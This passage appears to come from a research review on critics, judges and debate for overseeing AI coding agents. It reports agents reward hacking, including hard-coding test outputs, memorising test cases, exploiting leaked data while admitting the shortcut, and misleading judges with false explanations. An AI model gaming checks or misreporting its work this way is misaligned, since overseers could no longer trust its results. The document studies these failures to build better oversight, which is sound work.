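
| Judge | False positives, clear problems | False negatives, clear problems | False positives, ambiguous problems | False negatives, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
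| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Twelve examples are too few to rank the best judges. The researchers also reviewed only flagged solutions and a sample of the rest, so they probably missed any cheat that escaped every detector, and the true number of false negatives could be higher.

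GPT-5's errors on the ambiguous problems were mostly debatable. In one of its false positives, Claude Code had calculated the right answers and then adjusted the number of decimal places to match the arbitrary precision each test required. Both false negatives came from a problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 had not seen that test, so code written to satisfy it could look like an honest mistake. A critic with access to the visible tests and the console record would have a better chance of telling a hack from a mistake.

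Contest problems are probably an easy setting for a judge, since each solution is a single short file. Gabor and colleagues compare GPT-5's results in EvilGenie with METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 on more complex tasks. The share of hacks missed was 16.7% in both, but the share of honest work wrongly flagged was 1% in EvilGenie and 4.6% in METR's. They also cite another benchmark where judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

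Held-out tests are still useful because they cost less than a model judge, and text hidden in the code to sway a judge doesn't affect them. In EvilGenie, Gemini's edit was the only outright hack of an unambiguous problem that passed all the tests, so held-out tests are a reasonable first filter for hacks other than heuristics.

### Honest failures and unfamiliar tricks

Most of the solutions in EvilGenie were easy to clear of reward hacking. Kezendirane tested whether a model could tell manipulation from honest failures that inflated the visible score in the same way. The task was order matching, not programming, and the agent was a small Llama model. Its 60 runs included 14 attempts at manipulation and 35 honest failures.

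Each monitor read the full record of the agent's actions and a list of the changes those actions made. One prompt listed the two actions that counted as manipulation, while under the other the monitor had to judge any action by its effect on the score.

| Monitor | Manipulation caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), named actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), effect on score | 4 | 0 |
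| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, named actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect on score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt made Llama flag more or fewer attempts in both groups, but Gemini could tell them apart. Adding the list of changes did not help Gemini catch more. With the second prompt, it caught 11 attempts from the record alone and 9 when it also had the list.

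The fixed rules did best because they checked for exactly the two actions Kezendirane knew about. To test a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, he scripted runs in which the agent raised the share of orders marked complete by adding orders from outside the assignment and completing them correctly.

Gemini flagged none of the first 5 runs or the 25 new ones. In most of its judgments on the first 5, it described the extra orders accurately but did not conclude that they had inflated the score. Llama flagged all 25 new runs when it read the full record, and none of the 25 honest runs it saw for comparison. But its explanations described things that hadn't happened, so in the full protocol, a judge who checked those explanations might well throw out a correct warning.

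### Shortcuts hidden in the data

Some shortcuts exploit the task's data without changing the tests. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents tables of numbers with a planted shortcut and asked them to write programs that predicted one column from the others. Each agent could see its score on a public test set. The researchers then recalculated the score on a hidden set without the shortcut.

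In the first task, several rows came from the same source, such as one user or device, and the value to predict was

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is the row's measurements, β·x is the part that a program can learn from them, and b is a fixed amount that depends only on the source. The first two parts each account for about 40% of the variation in y, and noise accounts for the rest. An honest program can therefore explain about 40%. If the same sources appear in the training data and the public test set, a program can also estimate b by averaging the known values for each source, and explain up to 80%. The hidden set contains only new sources, so the extra accuracy disappears.

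The second task's public test set contained near-copies of training rows with the same answers. In the third task, the answers were random, so a legitimate program would average only 50%. A program that consistently did better on the public set had to be fitting those particular answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the runs using each agent's code, trace, final report and recalculated hidden score. Half the runs used a prompt that warned against relying on leaks, duplicates and similar shortcuts.

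| Agent | Runs judged as reward hacking | With the ordinary prompt | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
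| All agents | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in some runs. Among the runs with logged experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

These figures don't measure deliberate cheating alone, because the judges' instructions also counted ordinary optimisation that happened to fit the public test set. A programmer could exploit the near-copies without noticing them by choosing a standard method that predicts from the most similar rows. But in 404 of the 681 runs that both judges flagged, the agent's own writing identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid, according to another model that classified the text.

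The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People labelled 31 cases, chosen mainly because they were difficult. On the 25 where everyone gave a clear answer, each judge matched the human label 19 times. The judges would probably do better on typical runs. However, they had seen the hidden scores, which a critic in the protocol would not have, so the results don't show how well a critic would do from the record alone.

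The results show when a critic would need the record of the run. Both judges flagged 41 runs on the coin-flip task, and in every one the evidence came from the agent's actions during the run, not from anything directly visible in its code, so a critic that read only the final program would have had little to find. The steps the judges cited typically spanned about half of the run.

### The compiler that imitated its tests

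*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large projects with time limits of two to ten hours. One was to build a C compiler. The scoring system compared the agent's compiler with gcc, an established C compiler, on about 900 test programs, more than 780 of which the agent could see.

In one run, Codex with GPT-5.5 worked on the compiler for about 500 steps. It then stopped adding the language features that one group of visible tests required and instead wrote code to produce the outputs those tests expected. A scan at scoring time detected this and reduced the score to zero.

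A critic could probably have caught this in the same ways as the lookup-table compiler in SpecBench, and the record also showed the change of plan. The automatic scan worked because the task's designers had expected this kind of attempt.

In a different run, the source code contained little that a scan could have searched for. Gemini 3.5 Flash was building an interpreter for WebAssembly, a code format used by web browsers, and the interpreter had to reject invalid programs. The model's checker looked genuine but worked by recognising the particular invalid programs in the visible tests. The scoring system rebuilt the tests from the specification, so the checker's stored answers no longer matched.

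Desai and colleagues had a model examine the records of all 1,300 runs. It found some attempt at cheating in 13.8% of them and a cheat in the submitted work in 10.2%. The rate of cheats in submitted work was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the cheats it identified earned a passing score. The researchers describe these rates as lower bounds because the model could find only cheating that left evidence. A cheat that passed scoring and that the model missed would have counted as an honest success.

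The examination also found reward hacking attempts that the agent later abandoned. The scoring system scores these as ordinary failures, so a critic needs the record of the agent's run to find them.

### Self-critique and a separate critic

Having the solver check itself would take less compute. Zhao and colleagues tested this before SpecBench, in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). They had three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) revise code for 100 steps to raise a public score. They counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not a private one, so their figures include honest failures as well as cheating.

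On the 43 Kernel-Bench tasks, the agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The public score measured each program by itself, while the private score measured how fast a whole AI model trained when it used the program. The 10 ALE-Bench tasks were problems such as scheduling and packing, with a few public test cases and a larger private set.

In the self-critique, called "retrospection", the agent reviewed its earlier code changes and scores and answered whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, its warning was added to later prompts. Retrospection did not change the tests or the score that decided which version to keep. In some settings it happened after randomly chosen steps, and in another it happened whenever the public score reached a new best.

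| When the agent reviewed its work | Reward hacking, Kernel-Bench | Reward hacking, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped much more than reviewing 10% or 20%, and the reason is unclear. Chance may explain some of the pattern, especially on ALE-Bench, which had only 10 tasks and large differences between repeated runs. The setting that worked best on Kernel-Bench was the worst on ALE-Bench, so a developer could not safely choose a setting in advance.

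Prasad and colleagues had no more success with a similar method. They asked agents to label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure and to give a reason. Among matched runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate of reward hacking was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it.

Their other results suggest that agents often recognized the problem but cheated anyway. In 238 pairs of runs, the agent cheated both with and without the warning against shortcuts. It called its own method invalid in 9.7% of the runs without the warning and 26.5% of the runs with it, but still submitted the shortcut.

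This is a good reason to use a separate critic. A solver that admits to a shortcut has to give up its best score to act on the admission, while a critic can quote the admission to the judge. The critic can also run new tests, which was not possible in retrospection. The critic doesn't have to be a different model from the solver. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 as a judge caught all the known hacks on clear problems, including one by Codex, which also used GPT-5.

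None of these studies compared a self-critic and a separate critic on the same records. A separate critic can also be misled by the solver's reasoning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that model judges are fooled by false explanations and innocent-looking comments in code from solvers in training.

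## Critique of the critique, and the final judgement

Critics make mistakes too. In Guo and colleagues' study, one small model read that the official tests had passed, miscopied the result as "failed" and rejected a correct patch. A judge that trusts such a critique repeats its error in the verdict. Recursive critique is meant to prevent this: another agent checks the critique, and perhaps a further agent checks that agent's work.

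The protocol already assumes that checking work is easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues point out that a critique is also a piece of work, so judging one should be easier than writing it. A critique of a long mathematical proof, for example, has already picked out the steps that matter. If this holds at every level, a person could supervise work beyond their own ability by judging only the last critique in the chain.

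### Checking a finding and checking a clean report

For software, the argument works best when the critic reports a fault. If the critic says that the Django patch accepts the number 1 and gives a command to show it, a second agent can run the command without understanding how Django builds queries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes this as replacing something the reviewer must read and trust with something the reviewer can execute. But the command shows only what the code does, and the second agent may still misread the issue in the same way as the first.

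No single command can confirm a report that nothing is wrong, because that would mean the patch works on every relevant input. To refute the report, the second agent would have to find an input that fails, which was the critic's job. But if the critic lists each requirement and the command it used to test it, the second agent can at least rerun the commands and look for missing requirements. One of the prompts in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a study of the software that runs AI agents, similarly warns the agent that rereading code without noticing a problem isn't evidence.

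This limits what a check on objections can achieve. In the earlier example, a critic rejects 8 of 10 flawed patches and 18 of 90 correct ones. If a second agent examines only the rejections, and upholds 95% of the justified ones and 25% of the others (both figures are invented), then on average 7.6 flawed and 4.5 correct patches stay rejected. The share of rejections that are justified rises from 31% to 63%, but the catch rate falls from 0.80 to 0.76 because the second agent overturns some justified rejections. It also never sees the two flawed patches that the critic accepted, so someone has to review the accepted patches again to find them.

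Some systems don't check objections. In the standard design described in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, the critic's objection goes straight back to the solver, and the system accepts the solver's next version without another review.

### Whether each level is easier than the last

Wen and colleagues tested recursive critique on exam questions. A first-level critic reads two people's answers to a question and gives its own answer with reasons. A second-level critic reads the question, both answers and two first-level critiques, then gives its own answer. A third-level critic reads all of this plus two second-level critiques.

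Higher levels of critique take more work, so the researchers compared them with majority votes that took about the same total effort. They counted a second-level critique as equal to five answers, because it depends on two answers and two first-level critiques. Thirty-two graduates took part, and each of the five tasks had 64 multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | Best vote for equal effort |
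|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, and people usually took less time and felt more confident. But on four of the five tasks, critiques of critiques beat the best equal-effort vote by at most one question (1.6 percentage points), so most of the improvement probably came from having more people work on each question. In mathematics, the lead was two or three questions. The researchers also tried a third level on English reading and mathematics, where it reached 67.2% and 93.8%, about two questions ahead of the best vote on each.

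The same people then judged answers and critiques written by two Qwen2.5 models, on harder questions that the models answered better than the people did. On mathematics, people working alone got 43.8% right and the larger model got 63.3%. People who read two of the model's answers got 68.8%, and those who also read two of its critiques got 70.3%. Accuracy fell to 65.6% when people also read critiques of those critiques. Accuracy also fell at this third level in two of the other three combinations of model and subject, but rose from 64.1% to 71.9% in the last.

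When models did all the critiquing, the extra levels seldom helped. In most settings, the critiques were no more accurate than the models' first answers. On questions the models found hard, the first level of critique did help, but further levels added at most a point or two and sometimes lowered accuracy. On hard questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, Gemma 2 (9B) rose from 24.7% to 40.0% with one level of critique, but scored 34.7% with two levels and 37.3% with three.

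The models mostly followed whatever the previous level agreed on. When both answers were wrong, Gemma still reached the right answer in 13.6% of its first-level critiques. At the third level, when both critiques it was judging were wrong, it did so only 2.7% of the time. Qwen2.5 (14B) never got above 2% when both inputs were wrong. A software critic would face the same situation whenever a confident solver and a first critic both approve a flawed patch.

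None of this was agentic software work. The questions had fixed options, nobody could run anything to check claims, and the models date from 2024. The critics also had two answers to compare, whereas a software critic normally gets one patch. Wen and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to compare two items than to judge one, so some of the benefit may disappear with only one patch.

### Whether a critic helps a weaker judge

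An experiment on code tests the final judgement more directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked whether a critic helps a judge that is less capable than the solver. The solver answered a problem, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. After two rounds of speeches, the judge marked the answer correct or incorrect. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic.

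The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, with hidden tests as the answer key. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly. There were no repositories or console records, and the judge didn't run the programs.

The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. For each type of answer, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's labels of that type that are right and R is the share of answers of that type that the judge finds. The catch rates below are approximate and follow from the published shares of each kind of error.

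| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Catch rate, consultancy | Catch rate, with critic | Critic's own catch rate | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 39% | 67% | 73% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 51% | 78% | 78% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 30% | 53% | 49% | +15.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Code | 58% | 58% | 47% | +1.4 |
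| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 62% | 57% | 63% | −0.2 |

The critic helped the first three judges a great deal. The changes for the last two are small enough to be due to chance. Over-rejection did not rise in any pairing, so the first three judges did not improve just by rejecting more of everything.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Every model in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that wasn't enough. The GPT-OSS critic caught only 47% of wrong answers, fewer than its judge caught after reading only the solver's defence.

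The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. The researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of correct verdicts and decide whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample. In the three successful pairings, the judges had done such work in at least 88% of verdicts, with or without the critic's speeches. The GPT-OSS judge had done so in 82% of verdicts under consultancy but only 31% once a critic took part, and the Qwen3-4B judge dropped from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. No human checked Claude's labels, but ordinary labelling errors can't easily explain a drop as large as GPT-OSS's.

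The study has only five pairings, and both conditions fail in the same two, so it can't show which condition matters more. The successful judges may also just be more capable in general.

### The judge's duty to verify

In one code problem, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total s. The solver's program treated s as impossible only if it was less than n. In a simpler condition with no speeches, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. With the critic present, the judge learned that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. It then worked through n = 3 and s = 3, a case neither side had tried, where the total must be at least 5, and correctly rejected the program.

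In another problem, the solver's program printed 4 for n = 0, where the right answer was 1. The GPT-OSS critic pointed out that n = 0 was wrong, though it thought the program printed 0. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special case for n = 0 and printed 1. The code had no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. Running the program once would have shown that the solver, the critic and the judge were all mistaken about its output.

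Telling a judge to verify doesn't ensure that it will verify well. The original prompt told judges to trace an example and to treat the solver's defence as biased. In one case, the judge rejected a correct program that the solver and critic had both approved, citing a bug that the line above the supposed fault prevented. Removing these instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77, which cut the critic's benefit from 14.0 points to 7.3. The same change made the GPT-OSS judge worse, partly because it more often returned verdicts in a format the researchers' software couldn't read.

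The successful judges may also not have verified much. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that much of the benefit comes from the critic's better classification, with the judge probably "rubber stamping" it. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the R in the F1 formula) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The critic presumably went wrong on harder questions, so the judge might have struggled with them anyway. But the judges in the three successful pairings also came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. If a judge only reproduces the critic's verdict, a developer could use that verdict directly without running the judge.

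In the full protocol, the judge can run code, which is better than tracing it by hand. When the critic supplies a command, the judge should run it on a clean copy, read the output and check that the task requires the behaviour the command tests. The judge should not count a claim it can't confirm as a reason to reject. When the critic found nothing, the judge should check what the critic tested before relying on that result. These recommendations follow from the failures above, but no experiment has yet tested judges that work this way on repository tasks.

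The critic helps less when the judge is stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that also served as solver and critic, the benefit fell to 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt as well, the benefit was 1.9 points, which could be chance. Scores with a critic hardly changed, while scores under consultancy rose to nearly the same level. So a developer whose judge is as capable as the solver may gain little from a critic that only reads, at least on short problems like these.

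### What rebuttals add

In some versions of the protocol, the solver answers the critique before the judge decides. Elasky and colleagues tested whether this helps by showing judges only the solver's answer and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, the judges reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not change measurably. A single critique therefore gave almost all the benefit of a full debate. For the larger Qwen pairing, it cost about $0.02 per code problem instead of $0.06.

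A rebuttal can still be right. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand and left out a line that updated a counter. The solver pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. A solver working in a repository may also know things the critic has missed, such as why it changed a particular file, so rebuttals could matter more there. They may also matter more when a solver trains on the judge's verdicts, because deeper debates appear to make the judge harder to exploit.

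### How adversarial the debate was

In these debates, the solver defended its own answer and the critic was free to agree with it, so both sides said what they believed. One commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post said that this was not adversarial debate and sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" (a grader with some extra support). He accepted that a consultant that chooses its own answer is in some ways a more realistic baseline, but argued that research on supervising powerful AI needs to test the adversarial setting.

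The researchers agreed that their debate was not adversarial. They chose the open version so that consultancy would not look bad just because a consultant had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. They plan to train models in both settings. In their cooperative version, the two sides get no reward for agreeing, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer.

The open design matches the software protocol reasonably well, since the critic there may also report that it found nothing. But the solvers in the experiment had made honest mistakes, so the results don't show whether the judge would remain accurate if a solver knew its patch was flawed and wanted to hide it.

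The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Suppose half the answers are correct and a judge guesses at random. If it approves half of all the answers, it gets a macro-F1 of 0.50. If it approves 90%, it gets about 0.40, although it is still guessing. Judges in consultancy approve more answers, so the metric alone could create a gap between debate and consultancy.

In reply, the researchers recalculated the results with Youden's J, which here is the catch rate minus the over-rejection rate and is zero for any random guesser. All the pairings that had benefited kept their advantage. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, J rose from about 0.35 to 0.62. Plain accuracy also improved, by 7.6 points in that pairing and by about 11 points in each of the two successful logic pairings.

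Their later mathematics results show a different weakness in the baseline. For GPT-OSS, macro-F1 was 0.68 under consultancy and 0.75 with a critic, but it was also 0.75 when the judge saw only the answer, with no speeches. On those problems the solver's defence made the judge worse, and a developer could have avoided the harm by leaving it out. On code, the critic itself helped the larger Qwen pairing, which scored 0.83 with a critic and 0.66 with the answer alone.

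An earlier study by two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako (February 2026), found mostly the opposite. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The worst results came from a format in which two solvers each defended their own code. In that format, a GPT-5-nano judge approved 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako concluded that the judge had seen two confident debaters answering each other and assumed that one of them must be right.

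The later paper blames faulty tests and task descriptions instead. One task called for a function that returns a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January has 10 days, but the test expected 9. Both debaters wrote code that returned 10 and the judge approved it, so the judge was marked wrong. Errors like this could account for part of the result. They don't easily explain why the same judge did so much better under consultancy, though the later paper argues that they hurt debate more because a critic can truthfully say that good code will fail a bad test.

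### Scoring the solver's incentive to be right

Judge accuracy depends partly on how honest and capable the solver happens to be. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1.

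Suppose a judge reads only the solver's defence, and gives a correct patch a 0.8 chance of being correct and a flawed one a 0.6 chance. The score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If a critic joins and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.15, the score rises to about 1.61. The solver now does slightly worse with a correct patch but far worse with a flawed one, so it has a much stronger incentive to write a correct patch.

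Accuracy can rank two judges in the opposite order from agent score difference. If 90% of a solver's patches are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its agent score difference is zero because the solver scores as much for a flawed patch as for a correct one. A judge that accepted correct patches with probability 0.75 and flawed ones with probability 0.15 would be right only 76% of the time, but it would reward correct patches more than flawed ones.

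For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version that avoids infinite scores. Their formula for it simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false). If the judge only accepts or rejects, this is twice Youden's J, so researchers who report catch and over-rejection rates already have most of what they need. They also need a solver that argues just as hard for flawed patches as for correct ones.

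They tested 100 grade-school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the number of turns made no significant difference. The judge scored 1.24 without hearing any arguments. Consultancy, in which the judge could question an agent that might be defending the wrong answer, did much worse, scoring between 0.28 and 0.37. A stronger judge might resist persuasion better.

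The method depends on how well a model can imitate a dishonest solver when told to. The score is also an average, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could cause serious harm. They suggest measuring the worst case as well.

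## Sending the critique back to the solver

In the protocol described so far, the critique goes to a judge, who accepts or rejects the patch. A developer can also use the critique to get a better patch while the task is still open.

| Use of the critique | What the solver receives | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice during the run | A short message, either every few steps or at one chosen step | The advice disrupts a run that would have succeeded |
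| Revision after submission | A list of faults in the finished patch | A false alarm leads the solver to break correct code, or the solver fixes only the example the critic gave |
| Choice among several attempts | Nothing, or a request to start again | The critic picks a flawed attempt over a correct one |

### Advice every few steps

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to advise larger coding agents. The critic can't run anything, but after every five or ten steps it reads the task, the record so far and its own earlier advice. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and adds a sentence or two of guidance. The solver reads this before its next step.

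Under its instructions, the critic must not suggest commands or code, since the solver is probably better at writing them. It should also assume the solver is on track unless there is clear evidence otherwise, because needless advice can make a solver doubt itself and repeat the same steps. Once the solver has used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic should push it to submit.

Gandhi and colleagues first trained the critics to imitate advice written by Claude Opus 4.6. After this stage, only 29% of a critic's guidance was both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Opus's. They then trained the smaller critic, which has 4 billion parameters, to prefer the better of its own critiques, with Opus choosing. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each solver completed:

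| Solver | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

The largest gain was 16.0 points, for GLM with a trained critic of 8 billion parameters. Some of GLM's improvement came from submitting a patch more often, in 79% of its runs with the trained 4B critic compared with 36% without a critic. All six solvers are weak by current standards, so the results don't show whether such a critic would help a system that already completes more than 70% of the tasks.

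The critic sometimes lowered the total cost of a task by shortening the run. With the 8B critic, the total cost of a Qwen3-Next task fell from $0.08 to $0.03. Using Opus as the critic raised the success rate much further, to 38.2%, but cost $0.17 per task.

In one successful case, the solver edited a Django file with a command that inserted another copy of the same method each time it ran. The critic noticed the copies and told the solver to rewrite the file another way, and the solver submitted a correct patch ten steps later. In a failed case, an untrained critic told the solver to run a test script it had never set up. The solver stopped correcting its own work and submitted a corrupted file. The untrained 8B critic usually gave this kind of advice. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures to verify the work.

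Solvers can also follow advice too closely. When Gandhi and colleagues let Opus suggest specific code, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 26.8% to 40.6%, but on 23 of 50 tasks the solver copied more than 30% of its patch from Opus's critique, compared with 1 of 50 when Opus gave only general guidance. In another case, Opus mentioned two approaches without choosing between them. The solver took the wrong one and wrote 46 lines around a class that the official fix doesn't contain.

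A critic that has dictated part of a patch can no longer review that patch independently. If a judge still has to rule on the result, a different critic should do the final review.

### Advice at one chosen step

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, the critic checks a copy of the solver's environment and is instructed to "only read; change nothing". It messages the solver only if it finds a problem, sending a critique and a corrected next step that the solver is told to run immediately.

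To find out when advice helps, the researchers replayed 1,864 runs and intervened at every step before the last, using this critic and three other kinds of help. They then trained a monitor to pick the best moment. With Gemma 4 as both solver and critic, the critic's advice changed the scores as follows:

| Task | Advice after rewinding a finished run | Advice during the run |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | +2.2 points | +0.2 points |
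| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | +5.6 points | +2.7 points |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +5.1 points | +4.2 points |

The paper's headline gain of 7.8 points comes from an adviser that reads notes on the solver's past failures. This adviser beat the critic in all six of these comparisons. Some of the critic's gain may come from giving the solver a second attempt rather than from the critique. On ALFWorld, rewinding a finished run to a well-chosen step and continuing without any message gained 4.6 points.

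The critic may not have investigated much. On AppWorld it averaged about three model calls per intervention with Gemma but only 1.06 with Qwen3.6, which suggests that Qwen usually wrote its critique without looking at the environment first. None of the three benchmarks involves fixing bugs in a repository, where a critic may have more to check.

The study's measurements of harm are more useful for the protocol. When the researchers intervened at a random step of a run that would have succeeded, every kind of help lowered the average score, by as much as 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Qwen on AppWorld, so they limited how many successful runs the monitor could disturb. The solver's first error was also a poor guide to when to intervene. In runs that help could rescue, that error usually came in the last third, but help was most effective in the middle.

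### Revision after submission

A critic that waits until the solver submits can examine a complete patch, but the solver may then fix only the example in the critique and leave the underlying fault. If the critic reports that the Django lookup accepts `isnull=1`, for instance, the solver could add a line that rejects the integer 1, and the lookup would still accept 0. The official test, at least in Debian's copy, checks only the value 1, so this patch could pass if it also gave the expected warning.

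Once the critic sends the solver a test, the solver can fit its patch to that test, as it can with any other visible test. The critic should therefore state the requirement along with the example, and check the revised patch with inputs it hasn't shown the solver.

In a report Anthropic published in March 2026, one of its engineers describes a practical version of this loop. He used Claude to build whole applications with three agents. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator operates the running application through a browser and grades it on several criteria. If any grade is too low, the generator gets a detailed list of faults and tries again.

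The engineer separated the two roles because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. In the first version of the system, the generator and evaluator agreed on how to test each feature before the generator wrote any code. The stage for a game's level editor had 27 test criteria. A list like this could also help the evaluator notice omissions.

Making the evaluator a separate agent didn't make it strict. In early runs it found real bugs, then concluded they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs and rewriting its instructions wherever he disagreed with its judgment. After that, the evaluator still missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

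In the main comparison, a single agent and the full system each built a program for making video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the full system's game was playable. According to a summary by Nextpoint, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, compared with six hours and $200 for the full system. Each was run only once, and the person who built the system judged the results. The full system also had a planner and far more computing time, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

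More rounds of revision didn't always help. In a related experiment on web design, with 5 to 15 rounds per run, the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A developer who uses this method should keep the earlier versions.

With the newer Opus 4.6, the generator could do many tasks reliably by itself, and the evaluator became an unnecessary expense for those tasks. It was still useful on harder ones. In a music program, for instance, it found that the record button switched on and off but didn't capture any sound.

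Revision can even make a good solver's results worse. The critic described earlier catches 80% of flawed patches and rejects 20% of correct ones. Suppose the solver repairs half the flawed patches sent back to it but breaks a quarter of the correct ones (both figures are invented). If 50 of 100 patches are flawed, the solver repairs 20 and breaks 2.5 on average, a large improvement. If only 10 are flawed, it repairs 4 and breaks 4.5, which leaves slightly fewer correct patches than before. Developers can limit this damage by sending a patch back only when the critic can show a failure that someone else can reproduce.

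### Choosing among several attempts

A developer can have the solver attempt the task several times and let the critic choose one of the attempts, instead of asking for a revision. This avoids the risk of breaking a correct patch but doesn't help if every attempt is flawed.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for this purpose in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, using about 38,000 real conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The critic reads the record of an attempt and gives a score rather than a written critique.

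Real users seldom say whether the agent succeeded, so the researchers instead measured "code survival", the share of an agent's lines that remained in the final merged code. They could calculate this for only 4% of the roughly 150,000 pieces of work in the conversations. For the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 look for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a user asking the agent to undo its changes. They trained the critic to predict the features and, where available, whether the code survived.

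The critic predicted survival with an AUC of 0.69 on real work it had not seen. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

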